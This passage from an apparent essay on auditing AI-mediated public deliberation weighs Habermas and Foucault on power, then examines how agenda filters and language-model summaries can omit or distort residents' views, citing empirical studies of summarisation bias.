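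Biebricher thinks that Habermas misreads Foucault. He argues that Foucault's histories combine science with literature and rely heavily on rhetoric, and that Foucault claims only a modest sort of truth for them, not the objectivity that he denies to others. In an address after Foucault's death, Habermas allowed that perhaps he had not understood him well. But Biebricher's defence is of little use to an auditor, who cannot tell the council that an official has rigged its forum and present this as a partly fictional history. A better defence is that the charge of contradiction applies only to someone who says that reason is nothing but power. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault says that nothing would be more sterile than to put reason on trial.

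The charge that Foucault relies on hidden norms is harder to answer. Habermas complains that Foucault writes as though domination were bad but never accounts for the standard he is using. He therefore calls Foucault's work "cryptonormative" and his partisanship arbitrary. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser asked why anyone should resist domination at all, and wanted a way to separate acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones.

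An official who runs the forum and has read Foucault might say, "Of course I direct the residents. Somebody always does. I do it well, and they are happier than when they argued." We may be right to call this domination, but we have not yet given him a reason to stop.

Freyenhagen answers that Foucault openly stated his norm in the interview, which was to keep domination to a minimum. Critics overlooked it because they expected a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation. Freyenhagen argues that a purely negative aim is enough to guide people, just as we can want to be rid of a toothache without having a theory of health. The scale from open games to domination also gives us a rough way to compare arrangements. Freyenhagen thinks Foucault withheld a foundation on purpose, because a philosopher who tells people what they ought to do claims authority over them. Foucault preferred to expose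 how power worked and to support the resistance that already existed.

This shows that the norm was not hidden, but it does not answer Fraser's question. The shopkeeper needs no foundation for objecting because he already objects. The official does not, and Foucault can tell him little except that other people do. Freyenhagen suggests in a note that keeping domination low may be part of the modern outlook, which modern people cannot simply drop. If that is true, the official shares this outlook and we could appeal to it. But this depends on what modern people value, and some seem to value being well looked after.

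### Evidence and power in Aalborg

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg thinks Habermas lacks a foundation just as much as Foucault does. In *Ideal Theory, Real Rationality*, Flyvbjerg (2000) lists what Habermas requires of a discussion. Participants must have equal rights to speak and question, be willing to see things from one another's position, and be open about their aims, and differences in power must not influence the result. He adds that these requirements imply unlimited time. His main complaint is that Habermas neglects the power relations that stand in the way of such a discussion, and so says little about how to get closer to it.

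Flyvbjerg (1998), in *Habermas and Foucault*, makes much the same argument about civil society, the voluntary associations outside the state and the economy. He cites the political theorist John Keane's warning that the idea of civil society took the civilised European man as its model and rested on the exclusion of women. A debating club in 1800 could have followed Habermas's rules among its members while excluding women, and no transcript of its debates would have shown the exclusion. Flyvbjerg says researchers have to find out in each case whether people are seeking agreement, exercising power or doing both. He does not conclude that all communication is an exercise of power.

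Flyvbjerg's best-known case is a project to limit car traffic in the centre of Aalborg, in Denmark. In the debate with Flyvbjerg and Haugaard, the organisation theorist Stewart Clegg sums up the study by saying that rationality is a tool of the weaker parties, which the stronger ones can ignore. If the same holds for mediated forums, a resident who has a good argument but no other means of pressure will lose to a council that does not need to reply.

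Haugaard uses another episode from Aalborg against Flyvbjerg. In a radio debate, the alderman for planning waved a sheet of statistics and said it proved Flyvbjerg's numbers wrong. Flyvbjerg sent him the raw printouts and details of the analysis, and asked him to find the errors. Three weeks later the material came back with a message that the alderman's staff had found none. Haugaard says this is how Habermas thinks truth works. Flyvbjerg gave his opponents his reasons, and they had to agree because of the data, even though it was against their interests.

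Flyvbjerg accepts the description but does not think Habermas deserves the credit. He holds his research to the ordinary standards of social science and points out that Foucault called himself a "happy positivist". This reading of Foucault is hard to reconcile with Biebricher's, which presents him as half-literary, but it is more useful to an auditor.

Flyvbjerg says that nobody has ever proved a universal norm, and that people act on norms anyway, relying on values that their group shares because of its history. He denies that this means "anything goes", because people cannot think or want just anything at any time. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he suggests that anyone who doubts this should imagine asking the Romans to abolish slavery. But the example is unfortunate, because a norm that depended on what most free Romans shared would have given a slave no support. Flyvbjerg could reply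 that the slaves were a group with their own view of slavery. We would then need some way to decide between the groups, which is the sort of measure Fraser wanted.

Clegg goes further than Flyvbjerg and denies that any truth stands above such contests. He mentions an Australian election campaign in which fact-checkers showed that both main parties were making false claims, but this apparently did not change the claims. The alderman's retreat is consistent with this, because he had made a specific accusation in public that his own staff could check. But admitting that the numbers were right did not commit him to changing anything in the city. Evidence seems to have the most effect when someone has to answer it, so a good complaint will put more pressure on a council that has promised to publish its replies.

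### How power forms people who can object

Foucault's account seems to undermine the resistance he wants to encourage. If power relations form people's habits, wishes and sense of who they are, the shopkeeper's objection may itself be a product of power. In *The Politics of Our Selves*, the American philosopher Amy Allen (2008) denies that this makes the objection worthless. She holds that although power forms the self, the self can still be autonomous, meaning that people can reflect critically on what they have become and change it.

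Allen starts from a dispute between two feminist philosophers. Seyla Benhabib feared that if social forces wholly make a person, the idea of women striving for autonomy makes no sense. Judith Butler, who follows Foucault here, replied that people are able to act only because power has formed them. Fraser thought feminists did not have to choose, since culture can produce real critical capacities. A girl who spends nine years at school writing essays that give reasons did not choose that training, but at sixteen she can use it to argue against the school's rules. We therefore have to ask whether the training a mediator gives its users leaves them better or worse able to criticise it, since the fact that it trains them is not enough to condemn it.

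Allen wants to combine Habermas and Foucault. She thinks Habermas's tradition has been better at describing how society could change than at diagnosing how people are subordinated now, and that Foucault can supply the diagnosis. To make them fit, she interprets Habermas's norms as weaker and more dependent on context than he intended. Flyvbjerg considers any such combination futile because the two philosophers differ too deeply. But an auditor only needs to know what each would have her check, which doesn't require a single theory that contains both.

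### A form with a single box

Suppose the council's forum consists of one form. Each resident receives a link, reads the question about taxing unhealthy foods and sugary drinks, and types an opinion into a single box. No other resident will see what they write. A few days later, the mediator sends the residents a draft statement, and they rate how much they agree with it. Foucault's position suggests asking what kinds of speech this format allows, what kind of participant it trains people to be, and who can refuse or reverse it.

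The text box only lets one person answer the council's question in prose. (Who chose the question needs a separate check.) Nine shopkeepers can't submit a joint letter, and a resident can't reply to a neighbour or make an offer such as "I'll accept the tax if she accepts a later start". Requiring written answers also unintentionally disadvantages residents who speak well but write badly.

The auditor would miss most of this if she read only the usable answers. Foucault recommends starting from people's resistance, which he compares to a chemical catalyst that reveals power relations. Here she would collect the blank forms, the answers that attack the question and those containing only "ring me", then trace what the system did with each.

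People also learn from the form how to take part. It suits someone who has her own view before she hears anyone else's and who will confide her reasons to a reader that never answers. Foucault traces one modern kind of power to the Christian pastor, who looked after each member of his flock individually and had to know what was in their minds to do so. He says that from the eighteenth century, states, doctors, schools and employers took up the technique for worldly ends such as health and security.

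A system that predicts how much each resident will agree with each draft depends on knowing residents individually, and it then merges them into a single "we". Foucault thought the modern state was unusual in combining both kinds of power, over individuals and over the whole. Residents reveal far less in a questionnaire about lemonade than they would in a confession, though, and they can keep their secrets.

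Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people correct the mediator's predictions about them, but this would invite the shopkeeper to recognise himself in a profile. Foucault warns of a power that ties a person to an identity which he and others must recognise as his. The shopkeeper should therefore be able to say that he has not made up his mind, as well as correct the prediction.

Over several consultations, the shopkeeper may learn to write for the mediator. Suppose flat opposition never reaches the drafts but conditional support often does. By the fourth consultation, without being told to, he begins with "I could support this if", although he still thinks the tax is a bad idea. Foucault describes something similar in *Discipline and Punish*. Freyenhagen explains that people under surveillance there come to regulate themselves without fully noticing it. The auditor could compare the shopkeeper's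 early replies with his later ones, and with what he tells his customers. A change would prove little by itself, since people also change their minds for good reasons, so she would want to know whether he could say what had persuaded him.

Privacy also protects people. A woman who works at the bottling plant can support the tax without her manager finding out, which she might not dare to do in a public hall. Habermas's rule against coercion therefore counts in favour of the box. Foucault can also account for this protection, because he thought that power relations in a society sometimes limit or cancel one another, and the council's form weakens her employer's hold over her. But the form also separates her from neighbours who might have supported her, and Foucault was interested in struggles against whatever breaks a person's links with others and forces him back on himself. Whether the protection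 is worth the isolation depends on how much she has to fear from her manager.

Nobody has to fill in the form, but if the shopkeeper leaves it blank, the council will still publish a statement that begins with "We", and he will still have to charge the tax. If he rejects the draft, the mediator will write another. He can also exaggerate, or persuade his cousin to send in the same objection. These moves resemble the tricks of the nineteenth-century wife. However well they work, the council still sets the question, picks the software and decides when the consultation is over. The residents could reverse roles with the council if they could ask it a question that it had to answer in the same box, or submit a rival draft to the same vote.

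Even if the rule book grants such rights, the auditor should find out whether anyone has ever used them and what happened. If nobody has, she could ask a few residents to try. They may find that the rights work and that people had wrongly thought it pointless to use them, which would be an effect of domination in Freyenhagen's sense. Or the council may ignore their attempts.

### Where the two standards disagree

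The two standards mostly agree about this form. It breaks Habermas's rules because residents cannot question what others have said, and it does badly by Foucault's criterion because only the council can change it. Letting residents read and answer one another would fix the first problem, and would help with the second because they could then organise. Both philosophers would object to an official who hides his instructions, Habermas because the official deceives people and Foucault, on Freyenhagen's reading, because people find it hard to resist power they cannot see. This supports Biebricher's remark that the two often reach almost the same political conclusions.

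Habermas and Foucault differ over how the shopkeepers may fight back. Suppose nine of them close their shops for a day and threaten to do so every week until the council accepts rival drafts, and the council gives in. In Habermas's terms this is strategic action, because the closure convinced nobody. He could still approve of the new rule if everyone affected could accept it for reasons. Foucault would see people loosening a power relation that had become fixed, and he does not require them to convince the council first. If Clegg is right that the stronger party can ignore arguments, Foucault's view is more realistic, because the council may not listen to reasons until it is under pressure.

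Foucault's criterion does worse in a town where two factions take turns running the forum. Each faction, in its year, has the mediator leave out the other's objections. Everyone knows about it, and the losers can stay away, protest and win next time. It is hard to call this domination because the positions reverse so regularly, yet nobody ever has to answer an objection. Leaving out objections clearly breaks Habermas's rules. A discussion can therefore be bad even when the positions of power are reversible. Foucault's criterion misses this because he was asking when power becomes dangerous, not when people have convinced one another.

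His criterion is also hard to apply when a measure frees some people by restricting others. Suppose the council forbids the bottling company to pay residents for their endorsements. The company cannot reverse the ban, though many of its employees would like to. Freyenhagen allows that some domination may be the lesser evil if it prevents worse domination, but he admits that Foucault never explicitly discussed such cases. To call the ban the lesser evil, we have to decide whose freedom matters here and how much. Counting the people on each side might favour the company. The natural defence of the ban is that each resident is entitled to make up her own mind based on reasons, and that money should not buy anyone a larger say. This is very close to Habermas's rule that all may speak and question without coercion.

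An auditor needs no theory of equality to find out who can change the form. But to settle conflicts like the one over the ban, Foucault's criterion needs a norm of equal standing, which Habermas supplies. It does not need his argument that everyone who argues in earnest already accepts that norm, because the residents can instead treat equal standing as a commitment they inherited from their history and are unwilling to abandon. Flyvbjerg's appeal to shared history and Allen's weaker reading of Habermas both allow this. The official who thinks he directs people well could then reject equal standing without contradicting himself. The residents could still ask him for his reasons and, if they found them poor, elect a council that would replace him.

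## Checking who chose the question

Residents can ask an official for his reasons only if they know he made a decision. They can complain about what a draft leaves out, but someone chose the question before they answered it, and their answers contain hardly any sign of that choice.

Suppose 100 residents join a larger food-tax forum. A week before it opens, a student asks each of them what makes it hard to eat well in the town. Thirty say low wages, 28 the price of fresh food, 22 advertising and 20 a lack of time to cook. The council then asks them a single yes-or-no question, "Should we tax unhealthy foods and sugary drinks?" The 30 who blamed wages split evenly, because half think the tax would hurt the poor and half think it is better than nothing. The other 70 split 45 to 25 in favor. The council reports that residents support the tax by 60 to 40.

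The council's figures are correct, but they leave out the most common answer outside the library. The 30 also cancel one another out, so the tax would have led by 20 votes even without them. An auditor could read every form, confirm that nobody had threatened or excluded a resident, and find nothing wrong, because she would need the student's notebook to see that an answer was missing.

A box marked "neutral" might make things worse, because the town could look more united when people ticked it to reject the question. Bakker and colleagues measured how far a group already agreed on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone on the same side), leaving out anyone who chose the midpoint. On that measure the 60–40 result scores 0.20. If all 30 had ticked "neutral" in protest, only the 45 and the 25 would count, and the score would rise to 0.29.

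### Keeping an issue out

Around 1960, many American political scientists studied power by looking at who won when a town made a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that this method misses "nondecision-making", in which powerful people limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A form with one question is such a procedure if somebody chose the question to keep wages out of the discussion.

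The council has not exercised power over the 30 residents by Bachrach and Baratz's own definition. A has power over B only if the two want different things, B knows what A expects of him, and B gives way for fear of losing something he values more. Nobody threatened the residents, and they may not have noticed that there was anything to contest. Bachrach and Baratz instead class manipulation as a kind of force, because its target has no choice. Whatever we call what the council did, an auditor will miss it by looking only for threats or for people who gave in to them.

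Sometimes people don't raise an issue because they expect to fail, so nobody needs to keep it out. Bachrach and Baratz borrow a "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will probably like may see them all pass, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a council may report that it accepted every question residents proposed, even though they held back others because they expected, perhaps wrongly, that it would refuse them.

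Critics asked how anyone could study a decision that nobody made. Every council leaves countless things undiscussed, and most of these omissions are innocent. Bachrach and Baratz later answered that a researcher should look for grievances, open or hidden, and presume that people agree if she finds none. In our town, the student's notebook is evidence of a grievance.

### Shaping what people want

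The British political theorist Steven Lukes thought this presumption of agreement was premature. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most insidious power stops people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they notice and want. One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company had said very little on the subject. If our town's bottling company had spent twenty years telling people that higher wages drive employers away, perhaps nobody would have mentioned wages to the student.

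For Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests. He therefore has to say what is in the interests of people who don't complain, and the standard objection is to ask who decides this. If a bottling worker says he is content with his pay and a professor replies that he isn't really content, the professor seems to claim a right to overrule him.

Lukes replied that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free of the power in question, particularly by taking part in democratic decisions. The professor can look for evidence at times when that power weakens. Lukes pointed to low-caste Indians who had appeared to accept the caste system but converted to other religions when they could. In the second edition (2005), he conceded that people have several interests, which may conflict. He also conceded that the interests that count depend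 partly on what the researcher is trying to explain.

This reply leaves the choice to the people concerned, at least in principle, but somebody still has to judge when they are free enough for their choice to count. The council could give half the residents an open question, "What makes it hard to eat well here?", and the other half the tax question with space for comments. If wages come up often in the first half and rarely in the second, the tax question was keeping residents from raising them. If wages come up in neither, the auditor cannot conclude that anyone has misled the residents, because the pay may be decent. She could then compare the town with a similar one where the bottling company has no plant.

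### Where the Habermas Machine's questions came from

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues needed thousands of questions to train and test the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They had a language model generate the questions from examples, as Bakker and colleagues had done earlier, and then vetted them to reduce the risk of provoking offensive comments. This left about 5,500 distinct questions.

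Bakker and colleagues, who built the earlier version of the system, describe their procedure in more detail. Their program kept a generated question only if it was new, had more than 15 characters and contained the word "should". It would have discarded "Why do people here eat badly?" before any person saw it. The rule makes sense for debates about policy, but participants always start from a proposed remedy rather than an open question about the cause.

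In the manual check that followed, Bakker and colleagues removed about one question in six, for any of seven reasons. Several were routine, such as nonsense, technical jargon, false assumptions and asking what other countries should do. They also removed questions that were too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement. To avoid harm, they excluded proposals of violence and questions that they felt might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially where the discussion might harm people because of their race, religion, disability or sex.

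There is a good case for such a filter because the Habermas Machine cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions may produce a harmful statement, and they chose safer questions partly to reduce this risk. Without a filter, a Muslim participant might have to read a group statement that begins "We" and repeats other participants' hostility to Islam.

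The filter also allowed questions on serious topics. In 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Its nine questions covered topics including immigration, Brexit and the number of people in prison. In the earlier experiments, participants could press a button to report harmful content. They did so nine times across 746 groups, and each time they said they had pressed it by mistake. Nobody repeated the experiments with the rejected questions, so we don't know how much the filter contributed to the lack of deliberate reports.

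### Palomo Hernández's criticism

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that a language model and a few designers wrote the political agenda. He cites the American political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that only the members of an association should decide what goes on its agenda. He also expects a model that works from examples to reproduce old ideas of what is political. One of the example questions was about horoscopes, and he notes that the designers could instead have included the regulation of big technology companies. (Google owns DeepMind.) Another was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which may suggest that these taxes have already risen a lot.

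Palomo Hernández objects to the filter on the grounds that everything in a democracy should be open to challenge, including the procedure itself. By removing questions by hand, the designers set a limit that participants could not dispute. He adds that the published material does not explain what the designers meant by "extremist" or how they decided what to remove.

He is partly wrong about this, because Bakker and colleagues had published their seven reasons in an appendix. But they did not define "extremist", so the decision did rest on their judgment. One of their example questions was "Should we adopt blasphemy laws?", which another reader might have removed because it was likely to provoke hostility to a religion.

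Dahl's criterion is also too demanding for an experiment, because paid participants are not governing themselves. It would apply if a town took its questions from the same list. Palomo Hernández accepts that question generation is not strictly part of the Habermas Machine, which could run on topics that participants had chosen. His criticism is therefore mainly a warning to anyone who adopts both the system and its list of questions for public decisions.

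Palomo Hernández's best point is about matters on which almost everyone agrees. The designers wanted questions that would divide people, but a community may need to reopen something it has long taken for granted. If all 100 residents assumed that the bottling company paid as much as it could afford, a search for divisive questions would never turn up wages. This is the kind of silence that interested Lukes. Palomo Hernández thinks that AI cannot find such questions, which seems too strong. A council could ask a model to list assumptions that nobody in the town disputes, although people would still have to decide which ones deserved discussion.

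### Other ways to set the agenda

The authority that commissions a discussion usually chooses the question too. One advantage is that it can usually act on the answer. Our council can't set wages at the bottling plant, and residents might resent spending an evening on a problem it can't solve. But an authority can also use the limits of its powers as an excuse to avoid a subject. The council could, for instance, raise the pay of its own cleaners. In 2020, committees of the House of Commons asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The members could argue about flying and home heating, but the question assumed the 2050 target.

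Polis gives participants more say. The organiser chooses a topic and usually writes some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants can then add their own statements, which moderators may reject. If the organiser requires approval in advance, other participants see a statement only after a moderator approves it. One of the 30 could write "Wages here are too low for people to eat well" for others to vote on, but a moderator could reject it as off topic if the announced topic is the food tax. Seed statements also show newcomers what sort of contribution the organiser expects. People who have already voted and left may not see statements added later, so a low number of votes does not show that nobody cared about a statement.

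A broad topic reduces the first of these problems. Early in 2025, organisers in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and they could propose ideas as well as vote on them. Low wages would have been on topic, but moderators still screened the proposals. An auditor would need to see the rejected proposals and the reasons for each rejection to judge that screening.

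Participants can also propose the questions themselves, which comes closest to Dahl's criterion. Palomo Hernández points out that this also lets them leave out a divisive topic they would rather not discuss. But people with time and confidence propose more, and someone must still choose among the proposals. If each of the 100 residents votes for the problem they named to the student, wages win with 30 votes. If the council then holds a run-off between wages and food prices, the 42 people who named neither will decide the agenda.

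Tessler and colleagues picked topics for their citizens' assembly that participants in earlier sessions had rated as highly important. This gave the public some influence, but they were rating topics that the model had generated and the designers had approved, and the assembly's own members had no say. One of the nine questions was about raising the minimum wage, and support rose from 77% to 85% during the assembly. Adding such a question to our council's form would only partly help the 30, because the votes would show how many residents wanted higher pay, but not that some of them saw low pay as the reason people ate badly.

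An AI system could instead build the agenda from whatever people send in. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a design for this but does not report a deployment. A program represents the meaning of each contribution as a list of numbers and groups contributions whose numbers are similar. If the groups are broad, the 30 residents who named wages and the 28 who named prices might end up in one group of 58 called "cannot afford good food", which the council could answer by subsidising vegetables. Zaghouani recommends a method that arranges groups in a tree, so that an organiser can move from a broad group to the narrower ones inside it, where wages would again appear separately from prices.

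Zaghouani also wants to give extra weight to small groups and to groups that participants flag as under-represented. Participants could challenge any draft clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, with a slightly higher limit for people in under-represented groups. These measures only protect contributions the system has received, so they do not help residents who never heard about the exercise, or who left wages out because the invitation mentioned only a tax.

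### What an auditor should ask to see

The auditor should ask for every candidate question and, for each rejected one, who rejected it and under which rule. Tessler and colleagues state in their later paper on AI mediation that the Habermas Machine's deliberation questions and data are public. Outsiders can therefore study the questions that participants discussed, but to judge a filter they also need to know what it removed. If our council, itself a large employer and landlord, has rejected a dozen questions about pay and rents as "too broad", the auditor should ask it to explain. The council may have good reason not to publish a question that insults a minority, but it can still show the question to the auditor in confidence.

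She also needs the filter rules, including any built into software, such as the requirement that a question contain "should". To test the written rules, she could ask two people from outside the council to apply them separately to the same 50 candidates. If they often disagree, the rules are too vague, and whoever applies them is making the real decision.

Some ideas will not appear on any list because nobody dared to propose them. The auditor can look for these in the instructions and examples that the council gave the model, and in early drafts and emails. She should also ask residents and junior staff what they considered suggesting and why they didn't. A clerk might say that she dropped a question about wages because she assumed the bottling company would complain, although nobody from the company had contacted her.

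Finally, participants need a way to reopen the agenda after they have seen the question, since many people notice what is missing only when they try to answer. The 30 can add a question about wages if the rule requires 20 signatures, but not if it requires a majority. A low threshold would also let the bottling company's managers get their own question added, so the council should publish who proposed each one. Someone other than the official who wrote the first question should rule on disputed proposals before the council votes on the tax. If the council still refuses to discuss wages, it should print the residents' question, the number of signatures and its reason for refusing next to the 60–40 result.

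## Checking how positions were summarised

Even if the council asks a fair question and residents answer it honestly, someone has to shorten the answers before councillors will read them. Suppose six residents comment on a proposed tax on sugary drinks:

1. "Yes. I'm a dentist and I take rotten teeth out of six-year-olds every week."
2. "Yes, but only if the money pays for school meals."
3. "No. Drinks keep my shop going, and people will just buy them in the next town."
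4. "No. Families on my estate have the least money and would pay the most."
5. "I clean offices until nine. The garage is the only place open when I finish, so my boy has crisps and cola for his tea. Tax what you like, you've never asked me about any of this."
6. "I suppose so, as long as small shops get some help."

One summary might read: "Three residents support the tax and two oppose it. Supporters mention children's teeth, school meals and help for small shops. Opponents are concerned about costs." Another might read: "One resident supports the tax without conditions. Four are concerned about who would lose money or how the council would spend the revenue. One cannot buy proper food after work."

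Both summaries are accurate. A councillor who read the first would probably vote for the tax, while one who read the second might send the proposal back and ask why no shops open late. An official who wanted the tax could pick the first summary without lying. A language model could also produce it without anyone choosing it, and the residents might not object, because every sentence is true.

Whoever writes a summary has to select points, merge similar ones, count or rank them, and put the result into words. A language model usually does all this in a single pass and leaves no record of its choices. An auditor can still look for the effects of each step, and researchers have measured some of these effects.

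### Which points survive

The first summary omits the cleaner because it reports two sides and she takes neither. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests more generally whether models leave out unusual opinions. It had 18 models summarise Americans' answers to its ten questions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each answer. On average, answers that a program had picked out as unusual scored 0.036 lower than the rest, while the gap for answers picked at random was 0.001.

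Part of the larger gap probably comes from the method. The program picked answers whose meaning was far from the others, and a short summary of everyone's views will naturally be far from those answers too. The study has better evidence from two questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, each with 1,000 answers. For these, people judged for themselves whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said it did also scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

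The scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, much better than the next best model's 0.20 but far from perfect. The bias against minority opinions is therefore probably real, but it is hard to tell how it affects any one resident. Even if the average gap is small, some summaries could leave out the cleaner entirely.

A summary may also omit a comment because of its position in the input. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. They used another model to extract what a particular politician had said from each summary, then compared the result with the original speech. Two small models often ignored people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, as did GPT-5, though only weakly.

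Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce this bias. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries did, but it also exposed a political slant in Phi-4, one of the small models. Once Phi-4 dropped fewer speakers from the middle of the debate, it covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The Claude models had a similar slant. They also represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of that loss may have come from the translations.

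Other studies disagree about whether the order of the inputs affects the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier finding that summaries of tweets can favour whichever dialect group comes first. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) ran 195 tests on 13 models summarising news and found that fairness did not depend significantly on whether a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article came first. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) states that summaries of public contributions are sensitive to order, apparently relying on *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. That study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its appendix reports no consistent effect in the two models tested.

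The effect seems to depend on the model and the material. Parliamentary speeches are long and a summary has to attribute them to named people, whereas residents' comments are short and often anonymous. An auditor can test a particular system without settling the general question. She can run it ten times, shuffling the comments before each run, and check whether the cleaner's comment appears in the summary only when it comes first.

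### What the categories hide

The first summary uses the word "costs" for both the shopkeeper's objection and the estate resident's. The shopkeeper fears losing customers, and the council could compensate him. Compensating shops would not help the families on the estate, who would still pay the tax. A councillor who reads only "costs" might think that one concession would satisfy both opponents.

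*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that different models merge comments in very different ways. The comments came from a US Department of Agriculture consultation on what shops must stock if they accept payment from SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. The researchers asked four models to label 1,260 comments with a stance and a main argument of one or two words. On 150 comments that the researchers had classified themselves, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93% to 96% of the time. But GPT-5.4 sorted all 1,260 comments into 237 arguments on average, while Mistral Medium sorted them into 137.

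The labels from different models hardly overlapped, scoring 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels from one model under differently worded instructions scored 0.13. Some of this disagreement is only vocabulary, since the measure treats "cost" and "expense" as different arguments. When the models had to choose from 17 categories that experts had drawn up, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues say that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them. This seems right, because a category such as "economic impact" would cover both the shopkeeper and the estate, and every model could agree on it.

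Our first summary counts conditional support as support. If the council decides not to spend the money on school meals, the father's yes becomes a no, and the count changes from three to two in favour to three to two against. If the council also refuses to help small shops, only the dentist is still in favour. If a campaign gets 500 people to send in the same letter, a summary could count it as 500 comments or as one argument, and should make clear which.

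Zaghouani's proposed measure of coverage involves a similar choice. It scores how closely a draft matches each group of comments, then adds up the weighted scores. Suppose 90 people favour the tax and 10 object, and a draft scores 1.0 for the supporters and 0.3 for the objectors. If the groups are weighted by size, coverage is 0.93 (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3). If they are weighted equally, it is 0.65. Zaghouani allows either set of weights, so an official who reports "93% coverage" should have to say which was used.

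None of these studies had people summarise the same material, so we can't tell whether a person would do better than a model. The nearest evidence is about sorting comments. Najera and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT did well against human coders on stance but was less consistent on themes. They also had one person label 40 of the comments, look at the models' labels and then revise. Many of the revisions introduced ideas that no model had suggested. One annotator is weak evidence, but the result suggests that several models could agree and still miss ideas.

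### What changes in the wording

A model could report the cleaner's comment as "One resident noted limited access to fresh food in the evening." This is true, but it leaves out her anger and her complaint that nobody asked her, which is a criticism of the council.

The largest measurement of such changes comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the summarising tools in three web browsers. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The summaries toned down anger for 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger for 2.3% of the others. Microsoft Edge toned down anger most often, for 73% of the articles that expressed it.

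The effect on political slant was uneven. Articles favourable to Republicans received a more neutral summary 41.2% of the time, but articles hostile to them only 22.6%. For articles about Democrats, the two figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that journalists may express the two kinds of stance differently, which would make some easier to neutralise than others. Language models did most of the rating, though the researchers checked their ratings against people's.

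Xia and colleagues count less anger as an improvement, and it may be one for someone reading the news. In a consultation, though, the council has asked people what they think, and how strongly they feel is part of the answer. If model summaries tone down residents' comments as often as they tone down the news, councillors could learn that people object to a plan but not that they are furious about it.

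Older models also changed the framing of other material. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four models on media interviews and Amazon reviews. Most changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and a small Microsoft model did so in 34.5%. The models tended to play down praise in this test, so model summaries are not always too positive.

Changing the grammar of a statement can also remove information. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* gives the example of "how quickly cracks grow in glass", which becomes "glass crack growth rate" in academic English. The short form no longer shows how the words relate, so a newcomer has to know this already. In the same way, an official summary might describe the cleaner's evening as "late-shift food access barriers". Readers could then no longer tell who works late, which shops close or who could open them.

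Simplification is meant to help with this. The chapter reports that 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed it. But simplifying a sentence can also change its meaning, as in one example the chapter presents as a success. The original gives life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The simplified version says that babies born there in those years "were expected to live" 77 years if they were boys and 81 if they were girls.

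Rounding shrinks the gap between the sexes from 4.2 years to 4. It would also hide a later fall for males from 76.8 to 76.6, since both round to 77. The simple sentence also makes a subtler change by sounding like a forecast for those particular babies, whereas life expectancy for a period normally means how long people would live on average if death rates stayed as they were then. These changes matter little to someone who wants a rough idea, but they would matter in a debate about whether health was getting worse.

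In our example, a summary is more likely to misstate conditions. "Yes, but only if the money pays for school meals" could become "Yes, and the money should pay for school meals." The second version is easier to read, but it presents a possible opponent as a supporter.

### Testimony, anger and experiences without a name

Political theorists were arguing about these losses long before language models existed. Iris Marion Young, an American philosopher, objected that deliberative democrats equated reason with a calm, general and impersonal style of speech. People learn that style at universities and in professional jobs, so rules that seem neutral favour those who already have status. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that greeting, rhetoric and narrative also belong in political communication. A story can help people understand a situation they have never been in, as the cleaner's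 story does for people who finish work at five.

The political scientist Lynn Sanders went further in "Against Deliberation" (1997). She cited research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more, and warned that demanding calm, moderate speech can discredit people who are angry for good reason. Her alternative was testimony, in which people describe their own perspectives without first having to look for common ground. On her view, a summary that reports only what the residents share leaves out what they most needed to tell one another.

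The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a harder case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), in which people lack accepted words for what has happened to them and so cannot make others understand it or fully understand it themselves. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she could only give personal reasons for leaving, and she lost the claim. The term "sexual harassment" came later, when Wood and other women compared their experiences. A summary of her form that read "left for personal reasons" would have been faithful to what she wrote but would have omitted the harassment.

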